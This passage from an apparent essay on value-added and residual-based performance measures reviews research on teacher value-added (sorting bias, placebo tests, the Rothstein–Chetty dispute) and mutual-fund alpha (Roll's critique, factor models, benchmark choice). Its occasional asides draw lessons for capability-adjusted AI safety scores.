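| Pupils' progress towards goals the teacher sets | 0% | 10% |
| Commitment to the school community | 10% | 10% |
| School's value-added | 5% | 5% |

The district dismissed teachers who scored below 175. Those between 175 and 249 had a year to reach 250 or lose their jobs. A score of 350 or more earned a bonus of up to $25,000, and a second such score in a row brought a permanent raise of up to $27,000 a year.

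Dee and Wyckoff studied the effects with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares people just either side of a cut-off. A teacher on 249 performs almost exactly like one on 250, but only the first is at risk of dismissal the next year. A sudden jump in later outcomes at 250 should therefore be due to the threat. They estimated

next year's outcome = α × (1 if the score is below 250, otherwise 0) + smooth trend in the score + teacher and school characteristics + error

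where α is the size of the jump.

The threat had no clear effect in the first year. In the summer of 2011 the district first dismissed teachers for two low ratings in a row. After that, teachers just below 250 were 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily than teachers just above it, about 20% of whom left. Those who stayed raised their next score by about 12.6 points, or 0.27 SD across teachers. At the upper cut-off, the prospect of a permanent raise was associated with a gain of 10.9 points, or 0.24 SD, but that estimate became smaller and statistically insignificant when Dee and Wyckoff looked only at teachers close to the cut-off.

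The study is mainly evidence about observation ratings with serious consequences attached, and is weaker evidence about value-added than IMPACT's reputation might suggest. About 83% of general-education teachers had no individual value-added score, and the findings held when Dee and Wyckoff left out the teachers who did. Value-added scores also rose among the threatened teachers who had them, which suggests that more lenient observers were not the whole explanation. The top-rated teachers' gains came from components that depend on someone's judgement, not from value-added.

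The estimates also apply only to teachers near the cut-offs, and performance means the next year's IMPACT score, not an outside measure of what pupils learned. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal body that reviews education research, found that the working paper did not meet its standards for this design. The paper lacked the information needed to check whether teachers on either side of the line were comparable and whether dropouts from the sample had distorted the comparison. Dee and Wyckoff published a journal version in 2015.

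Rewards tied to test results alone have a weaker record. Dee and Wyckoff describe a three-year trial in Nashville that offered randomly chosen maths teachers up to $15,000 if their pupils reached ambitious targets. The offer had no detectable effect on pupils' scores or on teachers' effort.

The largest private attempt to improve schools by rating teachers also disappointed. From 2009 to 2016, three school districts and four charter-school organisations took part in a programme that the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation designed and partly funded. Each rated teachers by combining classroom observations with a measure of pupils' growth, and used the ratings to varying degrees in hiring, training, pay and dismissal. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018), an evaluation by the research organisation RAND, found that achievement and graduation did not improve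 dramatically compared with similar schools elsewhere.

The programme cost $597 million, of which the foundation paid $237 million, according to the summary by Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated*. By the end, most sites rated only 1% to 2% of their teachers ineffective. Teaching may have improved, but observers also seem to have become more generous. Low-rated teachers left more often than before, but they were too few to change average teaching quality noticeably. Large majorities of teachers agreed that outstanding colleagues deserved extra pay, but far fewer, from 24% to 72% depending on the site, said their own pay system motivated them to teach better.

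This is also an imperfect test of value-added, because the sites never fully carried out the plan. Three of the four states also introduced their own evaluation rules during the same years, so the comparison schools were going through similar changes. Stecher and colleagues noticed a conflict between using ratings to help teachers improve and using them to decide who keeps a job, and the sites generally chose to help teachers improve.

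More than 40 states overhauled teacher evaluation in the years after 2009, encouraged by federal money and rules. Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, used the staggered timing of these reforms to compare states before and after they adopted them. They found no average effect on achievement, with estimates precise enough to rule out gains as small as 0.015 SD. They also found no effect on high school graduation or college enrolment. States with more rigorous evaluation systems did not do noticeably better.

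Washington's results are hard to reconcile with this unless Washington was unusual. Dee and Wyckoff suggest that it may have been, because the district could replace the teachers it lost. Those who left after 2010–11 had averaged 255 points in their last year, while new recruits averaged 281 in their first. The district had also just raised salaries considerably. Many districts have neither advantage, and in the Gates sites few teachers received a low rating. The state study is therefore strong evidence that the reforms achieved little as states carried them out, but weaker evidence about a system that acts on its ratings.

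Houston's school district bought value-added scores from SAS, the company that also calculates Tennessee's, and used them in decisions about teachers' jobs. SAS treated its software as a trade secret. It had published a general account of its method, but a teacher could not recalculate a score from that. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and in May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, allowed one of their claims to go to trial. This claim was that the district was denying them due process because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct.

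The judge was also troubled that the scores depended on one another. Correcting a mistake in one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and could change everyone else's results. The teachers lost their broader claim that the scores were too unreliable for a district to use at all, because the law required only a rational connection to the district's aims. The case was settled before trial later that year, and Houston agreed not to end teachers' contracts on the basis of value-added scores that the teachers could not verify.

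An adjusted safety score would have the same weakness, because each model's residual depends on every other model in the fit. It should be easier to correct, though, because an AI evaluator, unlike a school district, has no pupils' records to protect. It could publish the full list of models, their capability and safety results, and the code that fits the line, so that any developer could recalculate its score. This is an inference from the Houston ruling, which concerned public employees and would not bind a private ranking of AI models.

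States have since retreated from the policy, but many have kept it in some form. Spaces4Learning's *Special Issue of Educational Researcher Examines Value-Added Measures* (2015) reported that more than 30 states had value-added measures in their policies. The National Council on Teacher Quality, an advocacy group that tracks state rules, uses a broader category that includes other data on pupils' growth. It counted 43 states that required such data in teacher evaluations in 2015 and 30 in 2022. The number may have changed since, but Tennessee was still using growth measures to evaluate teachers in 2026.

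### Where the three positions part

| Disputed point | Defenders of adjusted scores | Those who reject the residual | Those who favour limited use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: who gets which pupils | Earlier scores account for most of it | No set of controls can show that nothing is missing | Some bias remains and may recur every year |
| Choice of baseline | Pick the one that predicts best | Each choice decides what earns credit | Report how far the scores change under other models |
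| Noise | Use several years and shrink the estimates | Luck remains a plausible explanation for any one person | Average over groups and publish margins of error |
| Behaviour under incentives | Rewards can improve teaching | Rewards distort teaching and push people away from hard cases | Evidence from low-stakes settings may not carry over |

Experiments can narrow the dispute about selection. If they find no forecast bias, it is hard to argue that the sorting of students among teachers explains the scores on average. The choice of baseline is partly a question of fairness, which experiments can't answer. Whether to compare a teacher with colleagues at the same school or with all teachers in the district depends on what the district wants to reward.

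All three groups accept that the scores are noisy, but they differ over how much error is tolerable and who should bear it. A district that makes hundreds of decisions may make better ones overall with a measure that is right more often than the alternatives, but that does not help a teacher who loses a job through bad luck.

The effect of incentives is the hardest question to settle in advance, because a measure may change once people have a reason to influence it. Baker and colleagues give the example of American and British rankings of heart surgeons by patient survival, which gave surgeons a reason to turn away the sickest patients. A study of the rankings before anyone used them could have found them accurate and still missed this effect. The AI residuals calculated so far come from research in which developers had nothing to gain from a high score, so they cannot show how developers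 would respond to a reward.

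## Whether controlling for prior scores removes sorting bias

Sorting bias arises from how pupils are assigned to teachers. *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation* (Rothstein, 2009) describes many ways this can give teachers different kinds of pupils. Some principals group pupils of similar ability so that teachers can teach at one level, while others spread strong and weak pupils across classes. A teacher known for teaching reading well may get the pupils who most need help with it. Principals separate children who cause trouble together. They may also give the easiest class to a teacher they want to reward and the hardest to one they hope will leave. Parents press for the teacher they prefer, and some succeed.

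Sorting would not bias the ratings if last year's score captured everything about the pupils that influenced both their class assignment and this year's result. Rothstein's data on nearly 50,000 North Carolina pupils suggest that it doesn't. When he predicted fifth-grade reading scores from fourth-grade scores alone, the slope was 0.68. When he added tests from the start and end of third grade, the slope on the fourth-grade score fell to 0.43, and the test at the end of third grade had a slope of about 0.25.

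If two pupils had the same scores at the start of third grade and in fourth grade, but one scored 1 SD higher at the end of third grade, that pupil should finish fifth grade about 0.25 SD ahead. A model that controls only for the fourth-grade score predicts the same fifth-grade score for both, so the difference ends up in their fifth-grade teachers' residuals.

The older score adds information because any one test is a noisy measurement. Rothstein estimated that 14% of the variation in fifth-grade reading scores was noise that would not recur if pupils retook the test a week later. Several years of scores therefore help to distinguish strong pupils from those who were lucky on one test. Using three earlier tests in each of reading and maths, and 28 other facts about each pupil, he could predict about 84% of the variation in true reading achievement within schools. A principal who knows the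 children may predict more, and outsiders cannot easily observe how much this knowledge affects class assignments.

### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade gains

A placebo test checks that a method finds no effect where none is possible. Rothstein (2010), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, devised one for value-added models. A fifth-grade teacher cannot influence what pupils learned in fourth grade, before they met. Rothstein therefore added the pupils' future teachers to a model of their fourth-grade gains, where a gain is this year's score minus last year's. In outline, he estimated

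fourth-grade gain = school effect + fourth-grade teacher's effect + fifth-grade teacher's "effect" + error

If schools assigned pupils to fifth-grade classes in a way unrelated to their fourth-grade gains, fifth-grade teachers' estimated "effects" on those gains should differ only by chance. In North Carolina they differed far more. After a correction for sampling noise, the effects of fourth-grade teachers had a standard deviation of 0.193. The standard deviation for fifth-grade teachers was about half as large, at 0.099, even though they could not have affected gains made the year before. Pupils in different fifth-grade classes had evidently already progressed at different rates.

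This matters because of mean reversion, the drift back towards the mean that makes the usual slope less than 1. The fourth-grade score appears in two consecutive gains, with opposite signs:

fourth-grade gain = fourth-grade score − third-grade score

fifth-grade gain = fifth-grade score − fourth-grade score

A pupil who gets lucky on the fourth-grade test has a larger gain that year and a smaller one the next. In Rothstein's 2009 data, the correlation between the two gains was −0.42, and it stayed negative after he allowed for measurement error. A pupil whose fourth-grade gain was 1 SD above average can therefore expect a fifth-grade gain about 0.4 SD below average.

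Suppose a fifth-grade teacher receives a class whose fourth-grade gains averaged a quarter of an SD above normal. The class's fifth-grade gains should then fall about 0.1 SD below normal. Reading gains had an SD of 0.55 on the scale Rothstein used for scores, so the shortfall is about 0.055 on that scale. Chetty and colleagues found that an English teacher one SD better than average raises scores by about 0.10 SD, so inheriting this class could cancel about half of that advantage. A colleague whose pupils had a poor fourth grade would get credit for their recovery.

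The distortion is largest when a model fixes the slope on last year's score at 1. A fitted slope below 1 removes some of the reversion, but one prior score cannot remove all of it because the third-grade scores contain extra information.

Researchers have also tried comparing each pupil's progress with the same pupil's progress in other years. This removes the effect of anything permanent about the pupil, such as ability or steady support at home, and would solve the problem if schools sorted pupils only on permanent traits. Rothstein objects that schools also react to events. A principal may move a child to a particular teacher because last year went badly, and comparing pupils with themselves does not remove the resulting bias, because last year's bad result also helps to predict this year's gain.

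### What the placebo test can and cannot detect

Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, accept that the test detects sorting but argue that it does not prove bias. They simulated 200 schools, each with four teachers and 20 pupils per teacher, so that they could compare each teacher's estimated effect with the true one.

In one simulation, schools assigned pupils using test scores from two years earlier as well as last year's. This is realistic, since some districts don't receive the spring results until the autumn, after they have drawn up the classes. The value-added estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true effects after allowance for noise. Yet the placebo test failed badly, with an SD of 0.33 for the impossible effects, compared with 0.13 for the estimates of real effects. The same false alarm occurred when groups of classmates stayed together from one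 year to the next, and when schools assigned pupils on last year's score alone. In the latter case, it occurred because the placebo test fits a straight line to a slightly curved relationship.

Goldhaber and Chaplin also showed that the placebo test can miss serious bias. When schools sorted pupils on a hidden trait that affected this year's scores but was unrelated to earlier ones, the correlation between estimated and true effects dropped to 0.60, and the test did not detect the bias. In correspondence they quote, Rothstein himself called the test "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias.

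The false alarms depend on the simulations' assumption that older scores affect this year's result only through last year's score. Rothstein's third-grade slope of 0.25 suggests that this assumption is wrong for real tests, at least when the model has just one noisy prior score. If schools use the older scores to form classes, a model that leaves them out could be biased. But the bias need not be large. Chetty and colleagues estimated that leaving out scores from two years back caused forecast bias of at most 2.6% in their full model.

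*Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models* (Kinsler, 2012) showed that Rothstein's tests perform poorly in small samples and proposed an alternative that depends less on sample size. Other placebo tests have also produced impossible results. For example, *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) describes teacher "effects" on pupils' height.

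Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Does Student Sorting Invalidate Value-Added Models of Teacher Effectiveness?*, repeated the test in San Diego. They found impossible effects with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for real teachers, a slightly worse ratio than in North Carolina. They then asked whether the same teachers got the same kind of class each year. If a principal gives the most difficult pupils to one teacher this year and to another next year, several years of data will even out much of the bias.

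Koedel and Betts tested whether sorting persisted by calculating the average earlier gain of each class a fifth-grade teacher received and comparing these averages across years. The correlations were only 0.30 to 0.36, so much of the sorting changed from year to year. Richer models and more data also reduced the impossible effects that future teachers appeared to have on earlier gains. When Koedel and Betts compared each pupil's own results across years, and included only future teachers with three years of classes, the spread of those effects fell to zero after correcting for noise. They concluded that a teacher's first year or two of results may be too little to judge by.

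Koedel and Betts's success may not carry over to other districts. Sorting by earlier scores was fairly mild in San Diego, and the model that passed the test needed three consecutive scores per pupil, which left about half as many pupils as the simpler models. They describe that model as considerably noisier, so the test was also less likely to detect any remaining bias. A correlation of 0.3 still means that some sorting recurs every year, and Rothstein found that in North Carolina the classes a teacher received in different years were too alike for averaging to solve the problem.

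### Random assignment

*Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement* (Kane and Staiger, 2008) provides more direct evidence from an experiment. Kane and Staiger rated Los Angeles teachers using results from their ordinary classes, then used the ratings to predict pupils' achievement after the teachers were randomly assigned to classrooms. All the ratings had some predictive power. Those that controlled for earlier test scores predicted differences in achievement without bias, even though schools had formed the earlier classes as usual, without random assignment.

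The Measures of Effective Teaching project reported a similar experiment in 2013, and Chetty and colleagues cite both as evidence against large bias. But random assignment is hard to organise on a large scale, and Rothstein puts the standard errors in these experiments at about 0.2 or higher. The experiments estimate the slope relating actual differences between teachers to predicted ones, where 1 means no forecast bias. An estimate of exactly 1 with a standard error of 0.2 is compatible with true slopes from about 0.6 to 1.4, and therefore with forecast bias of up to 40%. Rothstein's earlier simulations had already suggested a slope between 0.6 and 1, so the experiments hardly narrowed the range.

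Random assignment within a school also provides little evidence about comparisons between schools. If pupils at one school get more help at home than pupils at another, randomly assigning teachers to classrooms within each school does not remove that difference.

### Changes in teaching staff

Chetty and colleagues needed many more classrooms than an experiment could supply, so they used ordinary staff turnover. Suppose a school has four fourth-grade teachers, and an average teacher replaces one rated 0.20 SD above average. The mean rating of the four falls by 0.05 SD. If the ratings are right, the next cohort should score about 0.05 SD lower than the last one. If it scores only 0.04 SD lower, the slope is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8, and the forecast bias is 1 − 0.8, or 20%.

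Across thousands of such changes, they estimated

change in grade's average score = slope × change in teachers' average predicted value-added + year effect + error

They averaged over the whole grade because a new teacher might get a different kind of class than the departing teacher had. Moving pupils between classrooms changes the classroom averages but not the grade average. They also calculated the ratings without data from either of the years being compared, so one lucky class could not raise both the rating and the outcome.

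This method produced the 2.6% forecast bias given earlier for the full model, with a 95% confidence interval extending up to 9.1%. Chetty and colleagues also used the tax records to test for sorting by parents' income and similar characteristics. Leaving these characteristics out of the model caused forecast bias of at most 0.3%. Children from richer families did get slightly better teachers on average, but the link vanished once the model controlled for the previous year's scores.

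The method assumes that when the staff of a grade improves, the incoming pupils don't improve at the same time. This assumption could fail if a school in a gentrifying neighbourhood attracts stronger pupils and better teachers together. In his 2017 reanalysis, Rothstein first reproduced the main result in North Carolina, with a slope of 1.030. He then replaced the pupils' end-of-year scores with their scores from the year before, before these teachers had taught them. If the assumption held, this slope should have been zero, but it was 0.144. When the average rating of a grade's staff rose by 0.10 SD, the pupils arriving in that grade were already about 0.014 SD ahead of the previous cohort.

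Some of the improvement credited to the new teachers may therefore reflect how well the pupils were already doing when they arrived. When Rothstein measured gains over the year instead of final scores, the slope fell to 0.889, which implies forecast bias of about 11%. Chetty and colleagues confirmed that the placebo result also appeared in their district, which Rothstein identifies as New York City. Other researchers found it in Los Angeles.

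In their 2017 reply to Rothstein, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff argued that the placebo test was at fault. If a whole school has a good year for reasons unrelated to teaching, the results raise the ratings of teachers who worked there that year and also become the prior scores of pupils who move up a grade. Improving ratings then coincide with higher prior scores even if the staff changes were effectively random. The three economists reproduced Rothstein's pattern in simulated data that satisfied all their assumptions. When they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the placebo slope in New York fell from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052, and the estimate of forecast bias did not change significantly.

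Rothstein had tried to rule out this explanation with a placebo test that used only demographic facts, such as ethnicity and eligibility for free lunches, which a good year at school would not change. The slope was small, at 0.035, but statistically significant. However, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff had found no comparable link with parents' characteristics in New York, and Rothstein's own slope fell to 0.001 when he included some classrooms that the original method had left out.

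Much of the remaining dispute concerns those classrooms. A teacher who appears in only one year has no other results from which to predict value-added, so Chetty and colleagues dropped such teachers and their pupils from the main analysis. Dropping classrooms can reintroduce bias from sorting, because the grade average then covers only some of the pupils. Rothstein kept everyone and gave the teachers without a record an average rating. His slopes then ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, and his best estimate was about 0.85.

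Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff object that teachers in the same school tend to have similar value-added, so an average rating is often the wrong guess. These errors make the measured change in staff quality less accurate, which lowers the slope. Rothstein agrees that this can happen but thinks the effect is small. Simulations by Chetty and his co-authors suggest that it could be about as large as the entire drop Rothstein found when he included all teachers.

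Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff prefer to look only at grades where every teacher has a rating. In those grades, they find no evidence of forecast bias in New York, North Carolina or Los Angeles. Rothstein calls these estimates imprecise, but their standard errors of about 0.04 are far smaller than those from the random-assignment experiments. However, less than a third of grades qualify, and their schools, which have unusually stable staffs, may sort pupils differently from other schools.

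| Analysis of staff changes | Slope | Implied forecast bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chetty and colleagues, preferred estimate for New York | 0.974 | 2.6% |
| Chetty and colleagues, with separate effects for each school and year | 0.957 | 4.3% |
| Rothstein, the same method in North Carolina | 1.030 | None |
| Rothstein, using gains over the year | 0.889 | 11% |
| Rothstein, including every classroom | 0.83 to 0.90 | 10% to 17% |

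The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that schools sort pupils, and that models with prior scores predict much better than models without them. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff say that all the studies of staff changes agree that at least 86% of the predicted differences are real, which slightly overstates the agreement, since Rothstein's lowest estimate is 83%. But they are right that forecast bias of 10% reduces the expected benefit of selecting teachers by value-added by only 10%. A district with a good case for using the scores would usually still have one if Rothstein were right.

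### Bias in individual scores

A teacher facing dismissal has a different concern, because low forecast bias can still hide errors in individual scores. Rothstein shows why by splitting a teacher's average class residual in one year into four parts:

class residual = true effect + lasting bias + this year's bias + noise

Lasting bias arises when a teacher gets the same kind of pupils every year. For instance, a teacher thought to be good with hyperactive children may keep getting classes full of them. Bias limited to one year comes from an unusual class that could go to a different teacher the next time. Noise includes chance events on test day, such as a dog barking outside.

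Averaging over several years reduces the last two parts but not lasting bias, which recurs as reliably as the true effect does.

With enough data to remove the yearly parts, the slope that measures forecast bias becomes

slope = [V(true effect) + C] ÷ [V(true effect) + V(lasting bias) + 2C]

where V is the variance across teachers and C is the covariance between true effects and lasting bias. If the two are unrelated, C is zero, and any lasting bias pushes the slope below 1. But C is negative if better teachers tend to get pupils who pull their scores down. When C equals minus the variance of lasting bias, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the slope is exactly 1, although individual scores are still wrong.

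Four invented teachers show how this works, with all figures in SD of pupils' scores.

| Teacher | True effect | Lasting bias | Value-added score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Q | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| R | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| S | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.10 |

The scores predict a gap of 0.20 between the top pair and the bottom pair. The true effects of P and Q average +0.10 and those of R and S average −0.10, so the predicted gap is correct and forecast bias is zero. Yet every score is wrong by 0.05. P and Q would get the same bonus although P is three times as effective, and R and S would face the same risk of dismissal although R is much better.

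To estimate the size of lasting bias in real scores, Rothstein has to assume how it correlates with true effects. If the two are uncorrelated, his preferred slope of 0.85 implies that the variance of lasting bias is about 18% of the variance of true effects, and a slope of 0.9 would imply 11%. He also cites Horváth's estimate that the correlation in North Carolina is −0.3, which raises the figure to about a third at a slope of 0.85. He therefore gives a range of 10% to 35%, but warns that other correlations would allow anything from 4% to 100%.

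If the variance of lasting bias is 10% to 35% of the variance of true effects, its SD is between 0.32 and 0.59 times the SD of true effects. If true maths effects have an SD of 0.14, as in New York, lasting bias would have an SD of roughly 0.04 to 0.08. Rothstein calculates that with a slope of 0.85 and no noise, more than a quarter of the teachers who scored in the bottom tenth would not belong there. With the negative correlation, it would be more than a third.

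Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff say in their reply that their study measured only forecast bias, and that the bias in individual scores could be larger than Rothstein suggests even if forecast bias were smaller than they found. They object to calculating the bias in individual scores from assumed correlations and want researchers to measure it directly.

### School value-added and admission lotteries

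Researchers have come closer to that kind of direct test with schools. Some popular schools hold a lottery when they have more applicants than places. The winners and losers differ only by chance, so later gaps in their results show the effect of being offered a place. Angrist and colleagues used lotteries in Boston to check school value-added, which estimates a school's effect on its pupils' scores much as teacher value-added does for a teacher.

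According to Rothstein, Angrist and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.86, with a standard error of 0.08. This implies forecast bias of 14%, close to Rothstein's own figure for teachers, but the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.70 to 1.02, so it just includes 1, which would mean no forecast bias. Angrist and colleagues then developed a more powerful test, which rejected the hypothesis that bias was zero at every school. They also estimated a correlation of −0.35 between schools' true effects and the bias in their scores. That estimate is very imprecise, but it has the same sign as Horváth's for teachers, and a negative correlation allows scores to be accurate on average even when individual scores are biased.

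The Boston figures may overstate sorting bias for teachers. Chetty and colleagues note that most sorting happens when families choose a school, and comparisons between teachers in the same school avoid that source of bias. Lotteries also provide direct evidence only about schools with more applicants than places, which may differ from schools that admit every applicant.

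## How far the choice of baseline decides the result

Researchers who rate teachers argue about how well earlier test scores capture what pupils bring to a class, but few doubt that earlier scores belong in the baseline. Fund analysts have never agreed that much. Since the 1970s they have disputed which index or set of factors to measure a fund's return against, and the choice often determines whether a manager looks skilled.

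Aragon and Ferson (2006), in *Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, describe the ideal baseline as an "otherwise equivalent" portfolio, which has the same risk and other relevant characteristics as the fund but does not reflect the manager's ability. Nobody can observe such a portfolio, and evaluators can disagree about which characteristics are relevant. If a manager favours small companies and small companies do well, the evaluator has to decide whether the equivalent portfolio should favour them too.

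### Roll's critique

The theory behind alpha expects the whole market to be an efficient portfolio, meaning that no other mix of the same assets offers a higher expected return for the same risk. Fama and French (2004) explain why in *Capital Asset Pricing Model*. If all investors agree about every asset's prospects, they all want the same mix of risky assets, and that mix has to be the market itself. But an evaluator can't observe the whole market. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, leaves out bonds, houses and private businesses.

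In *Ambiguity when Performance is Measured by the Securities Market Line*, Roll (1978) imagined a contest between portfolio managers. Each contestant picks a portfolio from the same list of assets and rebalances to the same proportions after every period. Judges periodically declare winners and losers, and consistent winners count as superior managers. Roll argued that the verdict depends on which index the judges use. If the index is efficient, every portfolio earns exactly what its beta predicts, so every alpha is zero. Alphas appear only when the index is inefficient, and they reflect that inefficiency.

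Two invented funds are enough to show this. One holds only northern companies and the other only southern ones. Each beats the risk-free rate by 6 points a year on average, their returns are equally volatile, and they move independently of each other. Neither manager has any skill. If the index is 75% northern, the northern fund's beta is

0.75 ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.2

and the southern fund's is 0.25 ÷ 0.625, or 0.4. Any mix of the two also beats the risk-free rate by 6 points, so the northern fund's alpha is 6 − 1.2 × 6 = −1.2.

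| Index | Northern fund's alpha | Southern fund's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 75% northern, 25% southern | −1.2 | +3.6 |
| 25% northern, 75% southern | +3.6 | −1.2 |
| 50% of each | 0 | 0 |

The evenly split index is the efficient one because it spreads risk best, and it is the only index that correctly shows the two managers tied. With either lopsided index, one manager appears to beat the other by 4.8 points a year, and switching to the other lopsided index reverses their ranking.

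The choice of index matters even though most sensible indexes rise and fall together. Roll (1977), in *Critique of asset pricing theory tests*, warned that high correlation between indexes makes their exact composition seem unimportant, but they can still lead to quite different conclusions. In the example, the 75% northern index has a correlation of 0.89 with the efficient one, yet it gives the southern fund an alpha of 3.6 points instead of zero.

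Dybvig and Ross (1985) showed in *The Analytics of Performance Measurement Using a Security Market Line* that an efficient portfolio always gets a positive alpha against an inefficient index, if the calculation uses a risk-free asset that investors can buy. But very inefficient portfolios can get a positive alpha too. Against the 75% northern index, an evenly split portfolio has an alpha of +1.2. The southern fund has the same return and much more risk, yet its alpha is three times as high. A negative alpha therefore still shows that a portfolio is inefficient, but a high alpha does not show that it is efficient.

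Ferguson (1980), in *Performance Measurement Doesn't Make Sense*, concluded that the rankings are arbitrary because the choice of index is arbitrary. That seems too strong, since an index built to favour a particular manager would often look peculiar, and investors could reject it. But Roll's argument does not depend on the index being peculiar. When the economists Mayers and Rice defended the method, Roll (1979), in *A reply to Mayers and Rice (1979)*, answered that they had not removed the ambiguity of having to choose an index.

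Roll accepted that residuals can give roughly correct estimates of how a specific event affected a share's return. The index's faults matter less in this case because they are likely to be much the same before and after the event. By analogy, a capability-adjusted score might be more reliable for comparing a model before and after a safety change that doesn't affect its capability than for ranking different developers' models.

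### Alpha as factors were added

In the early 1990s, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that the market alone did a poor job of explaining average share returns. They added a size factor, the return on small companies minus the return on large ones, and a value factor, the return on shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value minus the return on expensive ones. In 1997 Mark Carhart added momentum, the return on shares that have recently risen minus the return on those that have recently fallen. The calculation became

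alpha = fund's average return above the risk-free rate − (b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × value + b₄ × momentum)

where "market" is the market's average return above the risk-free rate, and each b measures how closely the fund's returns follow that factor.

A hypothetical fund has beaten the risk-free rate by 10 percentage points a year. Over the same years, the market beat the risk-free rate by 7 points a year, and the size, value and momentum factors averaged 2, 4 and 8 points. The fund's b values for the market, size, value and momentum are 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15, respectively.

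| Baseline | Predicted margin over the risk-free rate | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 1.0 × 7 = 7 | +3.0 |
| Market, size and value | 7 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 9 | +1.0 |
| Market, size, value and momentum | 9 + 0.15 × 8 = 10.2 | −0.2 |

In a real regression, the earlier b values would shift as factors were added, but the example keeps them fixed. The manager's risk-adjusted return goes from excellent to slightly negative, even though the fund did nothing different. Adding factors can also help a fund. A manager who held large, expensive companies during those years would have negative b values on size and value, and the longer formula would adjust for that.

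Wermers (2000), in *Mutual Fund Performance*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters across the industry, using the shareholdings of 1,788 US funds between 1975 and 1994. The shares the funds held beat the market by 1.3 percentage points a year, but beat shares of similar size, value and momentum by only 0.71 points. Another 0.55 to 0.60 points came from the kinds of shares the funds held.

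Expenses and trading costs took about 1.6 points a year. Managers' stock-picking fell about 0.3 points short of covering those costs if they get credit for favouring kinds of shares that did well, and 0.9 points short if they don't. Wermers declined to say which figure was fairer, and wrote that "the investor is then left to judge". The fair answer probably depends on what else the investor could have bought. In 1975 hardly anyone could buy a cheap fund that tracked small companies or value shares, so a manager who provided that exposure was doing something useful. Once such funds were widely available, investors had less reason to pay an active manager's fees for it.

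The choice of baseline affects rankings as well as averages. Lehmann and Modest (1987), in *Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, compared the single-market model with several versions of a multi-factor model and found little similarity between the resulting fund rankings. How the factors were constructed also made an important difference, so two evaluators who both use a multi-factor model might still disagree about which funds are best.

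*Do Benchmarks Matter?*, a study of 279 funds and 109 passive portfolios, found that different performance formulas generally led to similar conclusions when they used the same benchmark portfolio, but that a single formula could lead to different conclusions when the benchmark portfolio changed. AI evaluators should probably worry more about what goes into the capability score than about whether to use ranks or raw points, though the evidence for AI models comes later.

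### Indexes with alpha of their own

An index follows published rules and has no manager trying to beat the market. If a model gives an index a nonzero alpha, the model is wrong. Indexes can therefore serve as a placebo test for models of fund performance, much as students' future teachers did for value-added models.

Martijn Cremers, Antti Petajisto and Eric Zitzewitz ran this test in *Should Benchmark Indices Have Alpha?* (2012). Over 1980–2005, Carhart's four-factor model gave the S&P 500 an alpha of about +0.8% a year and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, about −2.4%, both statistically significant. A fund that copied the S&P 500 at no cost would therefore have seemed skilfully managed, and one that copied the Russell 2000 very badly managed. The S&P 500's alpha is also slightly larger than the 0.71 points Wermers credited to stock-picking, though he used a different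 method and different years.

The three economists traced the error mainly to how the standard factors are built. These factors give small, cheap companies far more weight than they have in the market, and those companies did well in the period. The model's broad market index was also a poor measure of US share returns. The economists proposed building the factors from well-known indexes that investors can buy.

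In *Benchmarking Money Manager Performance*, Chan, Dimmock and Lakonishok (2009) also found that estimates of abnormal returns for active managers and passive indexes varied widely across popular evaluation methods.

One remedy, used in *Passive versus Active Fund Performance*, is to compare active funds with index funds run through the same model, rather than with zero. In that paper, the best active funds' outperformance shrinks when measured against the spread of results among index funds, and disappears once the analysis also accounts for risk that the factors don't explain. An AI evaluator could similarly calculate residuals for models that had received no safety training. If their average was far from what the method predicts for such models, the baseline would need revising.

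Even after correcting for an index's own alpha, an evaluator still has to choose which index to use. In *Benchmark-adjusted performance of US equity mutual funds*, Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic (2019) made that correction for 1,281 funds whose stated index was the S&P 500. Only 36% were in the large-company category that the S&P 500 suits. The others included funds for small companies, single industries and foreign markets. When Mateus and colleagues used an index that matched each fund's category instead, about 30% of the funds in the top quarter dropped out of it, and nearly 30% of those in the bottom quarter moved up.

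Some funds may choose a flattering index on purpose, but the ranking would be unreliable even if none did. The substitution helped some funds and hurt others. With the S&P 500, 61.2% of the alphas were higher, so a sizeable minority of funds had been making themselves look worse.

### Norway's sovereign fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil wealth. The finance ministry sets the benchmark index, a mix of shares and bonds from different regions, and a branch of the central bank manages the money and tries to earn slightly more than the benchmark. In 2008 the fund earned much less than the benchmark. The government asked three finance professors whether active management was worthwhile. *Evaluation of Active Management of the Norwegian Government Pension Fund* (Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer, 2009) examined monthly returns from January 1998 to September 2009.

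They measured active return, the fund's return minus the index's return. They preferred it to alpha because letting beta move away from 1 is also a manager's decision, although the fund's beta was usually very close to 1. Active return averaged 0.02% a month and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The index accounted for 99.1% of the variance in the fund's returns, and the managers' own decisions for 0.9%.

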